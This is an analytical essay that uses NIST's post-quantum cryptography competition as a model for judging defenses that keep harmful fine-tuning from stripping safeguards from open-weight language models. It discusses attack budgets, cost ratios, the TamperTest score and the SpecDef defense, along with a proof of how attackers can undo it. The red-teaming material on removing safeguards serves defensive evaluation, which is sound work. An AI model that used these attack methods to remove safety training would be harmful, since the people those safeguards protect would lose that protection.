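NIST's list of second-round candidates had 26 entries. Bernstein gets 28 because he counts most merged submissions separately and leaves out two designs he considers new. The submissions that NIST advanced did worse than those it rejected. If NIST had chosen 28 of the 48 at random, and each submission had failed independently, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than 1%.

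However, as Bernstein acknowledges, the submissions did not fail independently. The ten breaks in the third row came from six discoveries, one of which defeated four related designs. One of his hypotheses is that cryptanalysts concentrated on the candidates that NIST advanced, in which case some of the rejected designs have flaws that nobody has looked for. Another is that NIST favored fast algorithms and that fast algorithms tend to be less secure. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Bernstein is also not neutral. He helped design several candidates, including one that NIST rejected in 2022, and has gone to court to obtain NIST's internal documents. NIST does not appear to have published a reply to his analysis.

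A quarter of the submissions that survived a year of public attack were broken within the next five years. That is probably an underestimate, because Bernstein counted every doubtful case as unbroken. None of the five algorithms that NIST eventually selected has been broken, so the later rounds did improve the field. But adopting a typical survivor of the first round would have been a considerable risk.

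Fine-tuning defenses will probably do worse than NIST's candidates, which came from a mature field with decades of published attacks and many of which had some mathematical argument behind them. Late failures would also do more damage, because developers cannot recall released models that rely on a broken defense.

### How long should a round last?

Most of the breaks in Bernstein's data came early. Analysts broke 21 of the 69 submissions, or 30%, in the 13 months of the first round. They broke 12 of the remaining 48 over almost five more years, or about 6% a year. So a fairly short first round can eliminate many weak designs, but the remaining designs need a much longer test.

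How much a longer test is worth depends on how hard people are looking. Suppose that a share p of submissions have a fatal flaw, and that attackers find any given flaw with probability q each year. The chance that a submission is flawed, given that it has survived for t years, is

p(1 − q)ᵗ / [p(1 − q)ᵗ + (1 − p)].

Suppose half of all submissions are flawed and q, the yearly chance of exposing an existing flaw, is 50%. Surviving four years then reduces the chance that a defense is flawed from 50% to about 6%. If q is 10%, surviving four years reduces it to about 40%. An organizer who reports only that a defense lasted four years leaves out q, which is more important.

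The value of q can also change suddenly. HAWK had been in NIST's process for about three years when Anthropic's agents found the attack in 60 hours. The agents drew heavily on earlier research, including the 2025 paper, so the three years were not wasted. Still, time under review is a poor measure of how much work has gone into attacking a design.

A competition for fine-tuning defenses should set a minimum length and a minimum amount of attack work for each round. The first round might last four months and require three independent teams to each use a full attack budget on every surviving defense. If a defense has had only one serious attacker by the end, the organizer should extend the round for that defense or list it as insufficiently tested. Four months is short by NIST's standards, but running and scoring a fine-tuning attack takes far less time than checking a mathematical argument,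 and base models soon become out of date. Later rounds could last six months to a year, with larger budgets and fewer defenses.

The organizer should also leave time between choosing a winner and endorsing it. SIKE and HAWK both failed within three months of advancing, and the publicity of being selected may attract new attackers. NIST gets this extra time because writing a standard is slow. An AI competition could create this time by announcing a provisional winner and raising the reward for breaking it during the next three months.

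### When should a break eliminate a defense?

The designers of SIKE and HAWK conceded, so NIST did not have to expel either scheme. A company with money or a planned release at stake may not concede, so the competition's rules should specify what happens after each kind of break.

A confirmed full break should eliminate a defense immediately, so that attackers can spend their time on the others. Waiting until the end of the round would mainly benefit people who want easy prizes for breaking the same defense again.

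Partial breaks are harder to judge. The HAWK-512 attack would have taken millions of years, yet it disproved the claimed security level. Similarly, a fine-tuning defense that falls short of its claimed budget may still be the best in the competition. The organizer could let the designers lower their claim to one of the smaller standard budgets, if it is above the minimum for entry. Each team should be able to lower its claim only once, to discourage teams from starting with the most ambitious claim and lowering it whenever someone disproves it.

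The organizer should not eliminate a defense because of an unconfirmed attack. If NIST had removed HAWK because of the paper posted on June 25, it would have relied on a wrong argument, even though HAWK failed for another reason a month later. Some claims also take longer to settle. Saarinen describes a 2026 paper that suggests an attack on Classic McEliece, a fourth-round candidate, but its authors could not run a complete test. He found no convincing evidence for or against the attack. A defense in that position should stay in the competition, but the organizer should not declare it the winner until someone has resolved the question. Such cases should be less common with fine-tuning attacks, since a second party can usually run the attack.

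The organizer will sometimes have to reject defenses that nobody has broken, because there are too many to test properly. Bernstein's hypothesis about cipher speed suggests that choosing the defenses that best preserve a model's general ability could favor weak ones. A defense may preserve general ability because it has hardly changed the model, and an attacker may then find it easy to undo. In the early rounds, it seems safer to set a minimum for general ability and give no extra credit for exceeding it. Among defenses that pass, the organizer could prefer those that have survived the most attack work.

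### Repairs that restart the clock

Designers whose defense has failed often say they can fix it, and sometimes they are right. Picnic, a signature scheme in NIST's first round, fell to an attack that used many signatures at once. Its designers produced a new version that avoided the attack, and NIST advanced that version to the second round. Bernstein treats the new version as a separate system and does not count the old version's break against it. By the same reasoning, the new version should get no credit for attacks that the old one survived.

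Changes can also introduce weaknesses. Bernstein mentions that researchers broke tweaked versions of two signature schemes, qTESLA and MQDSS, with attacks that did not break the originals. Analysts would have missed these weaknesses if they had assumed that a small change to a well-studied scheme left its security intact.

It is even harder to tell what counts as a small change to a fine-tuning defense. A cryptographer can often explain which parts of a security argument a tweak affects, but nobody can do that reliably for a change to a model's training. Replacing some of TAR's training data, for example, gave the second model quite different side effects. The following rules seem reasonable:

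| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Clearer documentation, or faster code that produces equivalent models | A tweak, and the defense keeps its record |
| A lower claim for the same defended models | A tweak, but the organizer records the original claim as false |
| New training data, settings or training objective | A new version, which must face a full round of attacks |
| A merger of two defenses, or an added component | A new submission, even if both parts were unbroken |

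When a change is meant to make the code faster, the organizer should train a few models with each version and rerun the best known attacks on all of them. If the results differ between versions by more than random variation would explain, the change belongs in the third row.

Organizers should first test a repaired version against every attack that worked on the old one. Passing is necessary but is weak evidence, because the designers knew exactly which attacks they had to stop. HAWK's designers amended an assumption to deal with the symmetry that researchers found in 2024, and a different symmetry led to the attack in 2026. New attackers therefore need time to study the repaired version.

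The rules should limit the number of repairs, perhaps to one per defense in each round. Otherwise a team could keep submitting new versions until one survived only because the attackers had tired of it. The public record should list every version and how it failed. A defense that survives on its sixth attempt is less convincing than one that survives on its first, even if both surviving versions faced the same number of attacks.

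A team that finds a flaw in its own defense should be able to correct it without penalty before the first round of attacks begins. After that, a correction should restart the clock, because an honest correction can look much the same as a patch for a published attack, and the organizer shouldn't have to judge the designers' motives. Restarting the clock doesn't disqualify the defense, and the team can enter the corrected version in the next round.

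### Keeping different kinds of defense

NIST chose four fourth-round candidates that rested on different assumptions from ML-KEM, to avoid depending on a single type of mathematics. That choice looks better since the recent quantum attack on lattice problems, because an improved version of the attack would not affect HQC. The choice also meant accepting riskier candidates. SIKE was the only remaining candidate of its type, so when it failed, NIST lost that option for establishing shared keys.

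Counting types can make a field look more varied than it is. Since HAWK's withdrawal, eight candidates remain in the search for additional signature schemes, and four of them, including UOV, build on the same basic idea. One good attack on UOV might eliminate all four, just as a single discovery broke four related submissions in Bernstein's data.

The same could easily happen with fine-tuning defenses, since most of the ones Zloczower and colleagues classified use the same strategy. Suppose nine of twelve submissions are designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress, two make the model lose its general ability under attack, and one filters the training data. If the organizer keeps the six with the best scores, it could end up with six versions of one idea. It could instead reserve a place for the best unbroken defense of each kind and fill the remaining places by score. A kind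 with no unbroken defense should not get a reserved place.

Defenses are better grouped by which attacks defeat them than by their designers' descriptions, which can be misleading. Two methods with different names and very different equations may both work mainly by disrupting the first few steps of fine-tuning, as TAR seems to have done. The organizer would already have the information needed to group defenses this way if it ran every successful attack against all the submissions, and it could revise the groups after each round.

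NIST's distinction between finalists and alternates would also be useful. A four-month round may be too short to retest filtering, so the organizer could list filtering as an alternate and test it on a separate, slower schedule. Otherwise the organizer would have to reject the method for lack of evidence or advance it on its designers' tests alone.

### If every submission fails

There is a good chance that no defense would survive. About 5% of defenses survived the four earlier re-tests of attacks on model inputs. If each of twelve defenses against fine-tuning independently had the same 5% chance of surviving, all twelve would fail 54% of the time. Shared weaknesses would make it more likely that they all fail.

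The organizer should state in the original call that there may be no winner. If it waits until the last defense has failed, sponsors who have paid for a competition will be tempted to lower the required budget or give the prize to whichever defense failed last. Developers might then take the prize as an endorsement of that defense. If no defense wins, the designers' prize money could go to a second competition or to the attackers.

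A competition without a winner would still leave a useful record. If twelve defenses each fail against a different attack, designers may learn something from each failure. If a single attack defeats all twelve, either the defenses share a weakness or the test has a flaw, and the organizer should rule out the flaw first. Researchers could also use the record to see how much harder each defense had made an attack and decide which methods to develop further.

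A company planning to publish a dangerous model with one of these defenses would know immediately from the result that the defense did not justify the release. The organizer could then keep the test materials, replace any exam questions that had become public, and invite new submissions when designers had something substantially different to offer.

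## Measuring the security margin

Defenses that survive a competition may differ in how close they came to failing, and some might have failed if the attackers had had slightly more computing power. A developer choosing between them needs to know the security margin, which is the distance between the best known attack and the point at which the defense's claim fails. Cryptographers can usually quantify this margin. An organizer can measure some of the same things for a defense against fine-tuning, but the results are less informative.

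### NIST's five strength categories

Cryptographers often measure the work an attack takes in gates, elementary operations that each combine one or two bits. The totals are so large that cryptographers write them as powers of two, where 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, 2²⁰ is about a million, and adding one to the exponent doubles the work. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. NIST estimates that finding the right one by trying them all takes 2¹⁴³ gates, or about 33,000 (2¹⁵) gates per key.

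NIST uses this task and four similar ones to define its strength categories:

| Category | Every attack must cost at least as much as | Estimated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | 2¹⁴³ |
| 2 | Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | 2²⁰⁷ |
| 4 | Finding two inputs with the same 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | 2²⁷² |

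NIST chose broad categories because it could not predict which quantum algorithms researchers would discover, or how fast and expensive quantum computers would be. It also recommended that designers offer at least one version well above category 3, in case attacks improved.

Breaking even category 1 is far beyond any real attacker. In *Update on category 1 security*, Perlner (2020), writing for NIST's post-quantum team, used the price of bitcoin-mining equipment to estimate that 2¹⁴³ operations would cost about 2⁶⁴ dollars, or 18 billion billion. Solar panels covering the whole Earth would take about 500 years to collect the energy. By this estimate, the attack costs between a million and ten billion times what a nation state might be able to spend. A scheme that only just reaches category 1 therefore has almost no margin over its claimed security level, even though it is far harder to break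 than any real attacker could manage.

This helps to explain a dispute about Kyber-512, the smallest version of the scheme that became ML-KEM. *Kyber security level?*, an online discussion post, cites estimates of 2¹⁵¹ and 2¹⁵⁴ operations for attacking it and concludes that they leave "very little margin" above the minimum of 2¹⁴³. The lower estimate is still 256 times that minimum. Another post, *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, describes the comparison with AES-128 as "a very close call" and accepts that Kyber-512 may fall slightly short if one counts only gates. But the best attacks on Kyber-512 also need a huge amount of memory, unlike trying AES keys one by one.

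How analysts count memory use can decide such a comparison. In the discussion that followed Perlner's message, Kirk Fleming posted estimates for the smallest version of Classic McEliece. The best attack he considered takes 2¹⁴²·⁵ operations if memory use is ignored, just below the category 1 minimum. It takes 2¹⁶⁰·⁴, about 245,000 times as many, if the operations counted for using memory grow with the square root of its size.

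NIST requires an attack to take more resources overall than an AES key search under any plausible assumption about the relative prices of computation, memory, energy and time. Alagic and colleagues acknowledge in their third-round report that people can disagree about which assumptions are plausible, and also about how much of each resource an attack needs, because many estimates rest on simulations and conjectures. If an attack needs fewer resources than the designers claimed, NIST may move that version of the scheme to a lower category.

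### Seven rounds out of ten

Nobody can run an attack that takes 2¹⁴³ operations, so cryptographers also study weakened versions of a cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input by applying the same function in ten rounds. If the best attack works on a version with seven rounds, the cipher has a margin of three rounds.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an improved attack on seven-round AES-128, which Claude Mythos Preview had found. One stage of the previous best attack tried 256 possible values, and the model found a way to avoid guessing. With some further changes, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure. It does not threaten the full cipher, or even the seven-round version in practice. The earlier work it builds on assumes an attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted under the secret key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages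 a second.

Attacks can improve a lot without reaching more rounds. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Both attacks leave a margin of 11 rounds, but only the second is practical. Cryptographers therefore report the resources an attack needs as well as the number of rounds it reaches.

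Designers may also publish a version with a small key as a challenge, so that attackers can demonstrate an attack that would take too long to run at full size. HAWK-256 served this purpose in the attack on HAWK. Researchers had thought recovering its key would take 2⁶⁴ operations, but the new attack needed 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Anthropic's researchers could check this result by running the attack. The attack on AES required too much computation to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the mathematics, although the model had taken only a week to develop the idea.

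### What would an attacker have to spend?

A competition first needs a unit for measuring the attacker's effort. Fine-tuning steps vary too much in size to serve as one. *A Few Steps Further* counts the tokens of text on which the attacker trains the model, including repetitions. According to the paper, however, different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and the count does not estimate total computation.

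NIST had to settle a similar question, and in June 2020 it announced four principles for judging a measure of attack cost, which Bernstein quotes in his replies to Perlner. People should be able to measure the cost of all known attacks, or at least find a lower bound. They should be reasonably confident that someone has optimized those attacks for that measure. The measure should reflect real-world feasibility better than the one it replaces, and it should not replace underestimates with overestimates. Bernstein complained that these principles can conflict and that, four years into the process, NIST still had no clear, stable measure.

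Processor time on a specified type of chip meets these principles fairly well, since anyone can record it and convert it into money, but it leaves out the cost of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on 305 million tokens. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost only about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. If the main obstacle is finding suitable text, measuring only processor time would make filtering look much weaker than it is.

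An organizer could therefore separately record the processor time and the number of distinct training examples that every successful attack uses. If one attack takes 100 hours and a million examples, and another takes 1,000 hours and 10,000 examples, neither is easier for every attacker, so the defense's rating should reflect both attacks. This follows NIST's approach of requiring a scheme to remain secure however one weights the attacker's resources.

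The nearest equivalent to a cipher with fewer rounds would be a defense at a weaker setting. For a method like TAR, this could mean simulating shorter attacks during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with both a strong and a weak filter. In the final stage of training, the strong filter removed about 9% of the documents and the weak one about 5%. A contest could require each team to submit its defense at quarter, half and full strength, then publish the strongest setting that anyone has defeated and the resources the attack required.

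The results at different settings would show how much longer an attack takes as the defense gets stronger. If the three versions take 40, 80 and 160 hours to defeat, doubling the strength of the defense doubles the time an attacker needs. If they take 40, 45 and 50 hours, there is little point in making the defense stronger. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about settings that nobody has attacked. Cryptographers can extrapolate from a small key to a large one because they have a formula for how the attack scales, but no such formula exists for defenses against fine-tuning.

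Each team's small practice model could also serve as a challenge version. But an attack might fail on a small model because the model can't learn the subject well, so the organizer would have to run the same attack on a control of the same size.

### Reading a cost curve

A cost curve shows how far an attacker gets with a given amount of resources. *A Few Steps Further* plots harmfulness and general ability against the number of training tokens in separate graphs. Each graph includes the undefended model under the same attack.

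In some of the runs, general ability fell as harmfulness rose, but both can also rise. In one attack on Llama 2 protected by a defense called Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

To get a single figure for attack effort from the curves, an organizer can find the first point where harmfulness is above the threshold and the loss of general ability is within the capability bound. If the attack never reaches such a point, the organizer should report a lower bound, such as "more than 2,000 hours", because the length of the test depends on when the tester stopped and doesn't measure the full strength of the defense.

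The early part of a curve can also overstate how much training an attack needs. Fine-tuning programs often begin with very small changes to the weights and increase them gradually, on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. Zloczower and colleagues took their measurements within one long run, and point out that an attacker who planned a short run from the start might succeed with less training. A competition would need separate attacks planned for each standard budget, at least for the finalists.

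### TamperTest's single score

A ranking needs one number per model, and Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose one called the tamper resistance integral (TRI). After t steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack, they define

Safety(t) = 1 − the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity exam,

Capability(t) = the model's average score on three general exams.

They multiply the two and add up the results over an attack of T steps:

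TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt.

In practice, Dahlgren and Muhamed test the model every 100 steps for 500 steps. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack rather than totals. Multiplying safety by capability at each moment prevents a model from earning a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. Dahlgren and Muhamed also argue that a model that holds out for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both finish in the same state. Testing only before and after the attack would miss this difference.

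However, two very different defenses can get the same TRI. Suppose two models keep a general score of 60% throughout the attack. The first scores 25% on the biosecurity exam for 400 steps and 70% for the last 100. The second scores 34% throughout. Average safety is 0.66 for both, so both have a TRI of about 0.40, even though only the first attacker finishes with a model that answers most of the exam correctly.

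Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models, and the top two had no tamper-resistance defense. Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, came first with 0.358. A model can do well on this measure because it knew little about biosecurity to begin with, and there is no control to separate that from resistance to attack. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, the highest of the three defended models, but its average capability was only 0.144.

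The safety figure of 0.917 is suspicious because it means that TAR scored about 8% on the exam. Guessing would score about 25%, giving a safety of 0.75. The most likely explanation is that TAR often failed to give a usable answer, as it had in TamperBench, and the formula counts those failures as extra safety.

Small differences in the ranking don't mean much either. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training as outperforming the undefended baseline, but the scores were 0.321 and 0.316, and the baseline was a different model, Llama 3.1. Each exam had only 100 questions, and changing one attack setting moved the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap.

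The TRI also averages over four attacks instead of using the most successful one. It penalizes a model that loses its general ability under attack, even though some defenses are designed to cause this loss and such an attack would fail under the capability bound. An organizer could publish the TRI as a summary but should not use it to choose a winner.

### Dividing by the cost on the control

A simpler measure is to compare how much an attacker has to spend with and without the defense. Let C(θ) be the cost of the cheapest known successful attack on a model with weights θ. If θ_d is the defended model and θ_c the control, the cost ratio is

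R = C(θ_d) / C(θ_c).

A ratio of one means the defense adds nothing, and most published defenses seem to be close to this. *A Few Steps Further* reports that in most runs, harmfulness rose "over the same range of training tokens" in the defended model as in the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues did not calculate a ratio, which would depend on the threshold. The Vaccine model that reached 0.393 passed a threshold of 0.3 but not 0.4, so its ratio at 0.4 is unknown.

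The following example uses made-up hours and a price of $3 an hour. The last row describes a hypothetical defense far better than the ones in that study.

| Model | Cheapest successful attack | Price | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 hours | $60 | 1 |
| Defense typical of the published results | 22 hours | $66 | 1.1 |
| Hypothetical strong defense | 1,000 hours | $3,000 | 50 |

A ratio of 50 would be remarkable, but it is less than six doublings. The critic of Kyber-512 considered eight doublings above the minimum very little margin. That minimum was already out of everyone's reach, whereas the hypothetical defense starts from $60.

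The ratio measures how much protection a defense adds, but not whether the designers' claim about it is true. If the designers of the hypothetical defense claimed it would resist 200 hours of processor time, the best known attack, which takes 1,000 hours, would give the claim a margin of five. If they claimed 2,000 hours, the same attack would be a partial break. The organizer should also publish the absolute cost of the attack, because a defense with a large ratio can still be cheap to break. If removing a safeguard from the control costs $1, a ratio of 50 means that removing it from the defended model costs only $50.

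Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned Llama models with and without published defenses until the models scored 60% on the WMDP biosecurity exam. Under the fastest attack on each, the undefended model took 10 steps on average, and models with defenses added after training took between 20 and 66, with TAR taking the longest. These defenses therefore multiplied the number of steps by 2 to 6.6. The figures are rough because the researchers seem to have checked the score only every ten steps. They may also overstate the defenses' effect, since the undefended model started at 48% and had less to learn.

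### The ceiling

Instead of attacking the defended model, an attacker can teach the dangerous ability to another open-weight model that has no such defense. If this takes 600 hours of processor time in the example above, nobody would spend 1,000 hours breaking the hypothetical defense, so its effective ratio is 30 rather than 50. The processor time needed to teach an unprotected model therefore sets an upper limit on the protection that any defense can provide.

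For refusals, the ceiling is close to the cost of attacking the control, because similar models without the defense are usually available. For missing knowledge, it may be higher, depending on how many open models already have that knowledge. If they all do, the attacker can use one of them for free. The ceiling is useful only when every available model of similar ability lacks the knowledge and someone would have to train a model on it.

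Filtered models never learned the material, so they give some idea of how high the ceiling might then be. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning were not enough to restore the missing knowledge. But a strongly filtered model from the same project reached 60% after about 126 steps under the most aggressive attack Rosati and colleagues tried. The two tests may have measured different things, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed the guessable questions, while Rosati and colleagues appear to have used the ordinary exam. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning how to take the exam. The result still makes the 10,000-step figure less certain, and a competition should repeat the test without the guessable questions.

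The ceiling also falls whenever someone publishes a more knowledgeable model or a good set of training data, and the developer of the defended model can't control either.

### Why a margin for weights is worth less than one for ciphers

A cipher's designers can increase the attacker's work exponentially while adding little work for users. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key raises the estimated work of an attack from 2¹⁴³ to 2²⁷² gates, but increases the number of rounds only from 10 to 14. No known setting in a fine-tuning defense has a similar effect. A cost ratio also has no hardness assumption behind it, so it describes only the attacks that people have tried, and a better attack could quickly bring a ratio of 50 down to 1.

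Falling prices also matter more for published weights than for cryptography. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $3,000 attack on the hypothetical defense would cost $60 after about 11 years, the same as attacking the control today. The ratio would still be 50, because attacks on the control would also be cheaper, but the defense would no longer protect anything. At the same rate, Perlner's estimate implies that a category 1 attack would remain out of a nation state's reach for 40 to 66 years. NIST could also tell users to switch to longer keys before then, and one purpose of the strength categories is to help it decide when to do so. Developers can't similarly upgrade the defense on weights they have already published.

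### A proven limit on slowing down training

For one large class of defenses, there is now a mathematical argument that the attacker's cost can't grow exponentially. Rosati and colleagues, whose lead author also led the work on RepNoise, studied methods that try to make fine-tuning slow. Their analysis starts from a standard result about training. Let L measure how sharply the gradient can change as the weights change. If L is large, the training program has to take small steps or it will overshoot. In the general case, the number of steps N that it needs satisfies

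N ≥ (L · d)² / ε²,

where d is the distance between the starting weights and the weights it is looking for, and ε is how closely it has to approach a solution. A defender who makes L ten times larger therefore raises this bound a hundredfold.

Rosati and colleagues built a defense, SpecDef, that does this directly. It multiplies certain values in the weights by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay almost the same. Applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds. At high enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning made the defended models stop working, and several more sophisticated training programs didn't avoid this. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

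The multiplier looks like the setting that other defenses lack, since the defender can raise it as high as they like. But the researchers also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger. If M is the largest of the values that SpecDef has increased, an attacker who makes the model about k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k).

Suppose fine-tuning works again once the value is down to 100. If the defender sets the multiplier M to a million, the attacker needs k = 3, because the cube root of a million is 100. If the defender raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs k = 6. Squaring M only doubles the size of the attacker's model. The computation the attacker needs grows with the logarithm of M, whereas for a cipher it grows exponentially with key length.

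An experiment on a model with 360 million parameters showed the same pattern. With multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million, the attacker had to make the model roughly four, six and ten times larger. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The researchers lacked the resources to run the full attack on a model with eight billion parameters, so they tested it on a single layer of that model.

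The theorem gives an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, whereas cryptographers want proofs of a lower limit. Rosati and colleagues think that attacks requiring far fewer resources are unlikely, but they have not proved it. The theorem also depends on technical assumptions about the network and covers only defenses that work by slowing down training. It would not apply, for example, to a method that made suitable training data hard to obtain. The researchers also leave out attackers who can train a model from scratch, or who use the defended model's answers to train another one.

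They still see a use for SpecDef where there is no adversary, such as preventing a company from removing safeguards by accident. For security against determined attackers, they suggest exploring methods such as special hardware and encryption, which could give the defender a secret key again and perhaps a hardness assumption. But if people need a key or approved hardware to run or change a model, it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.
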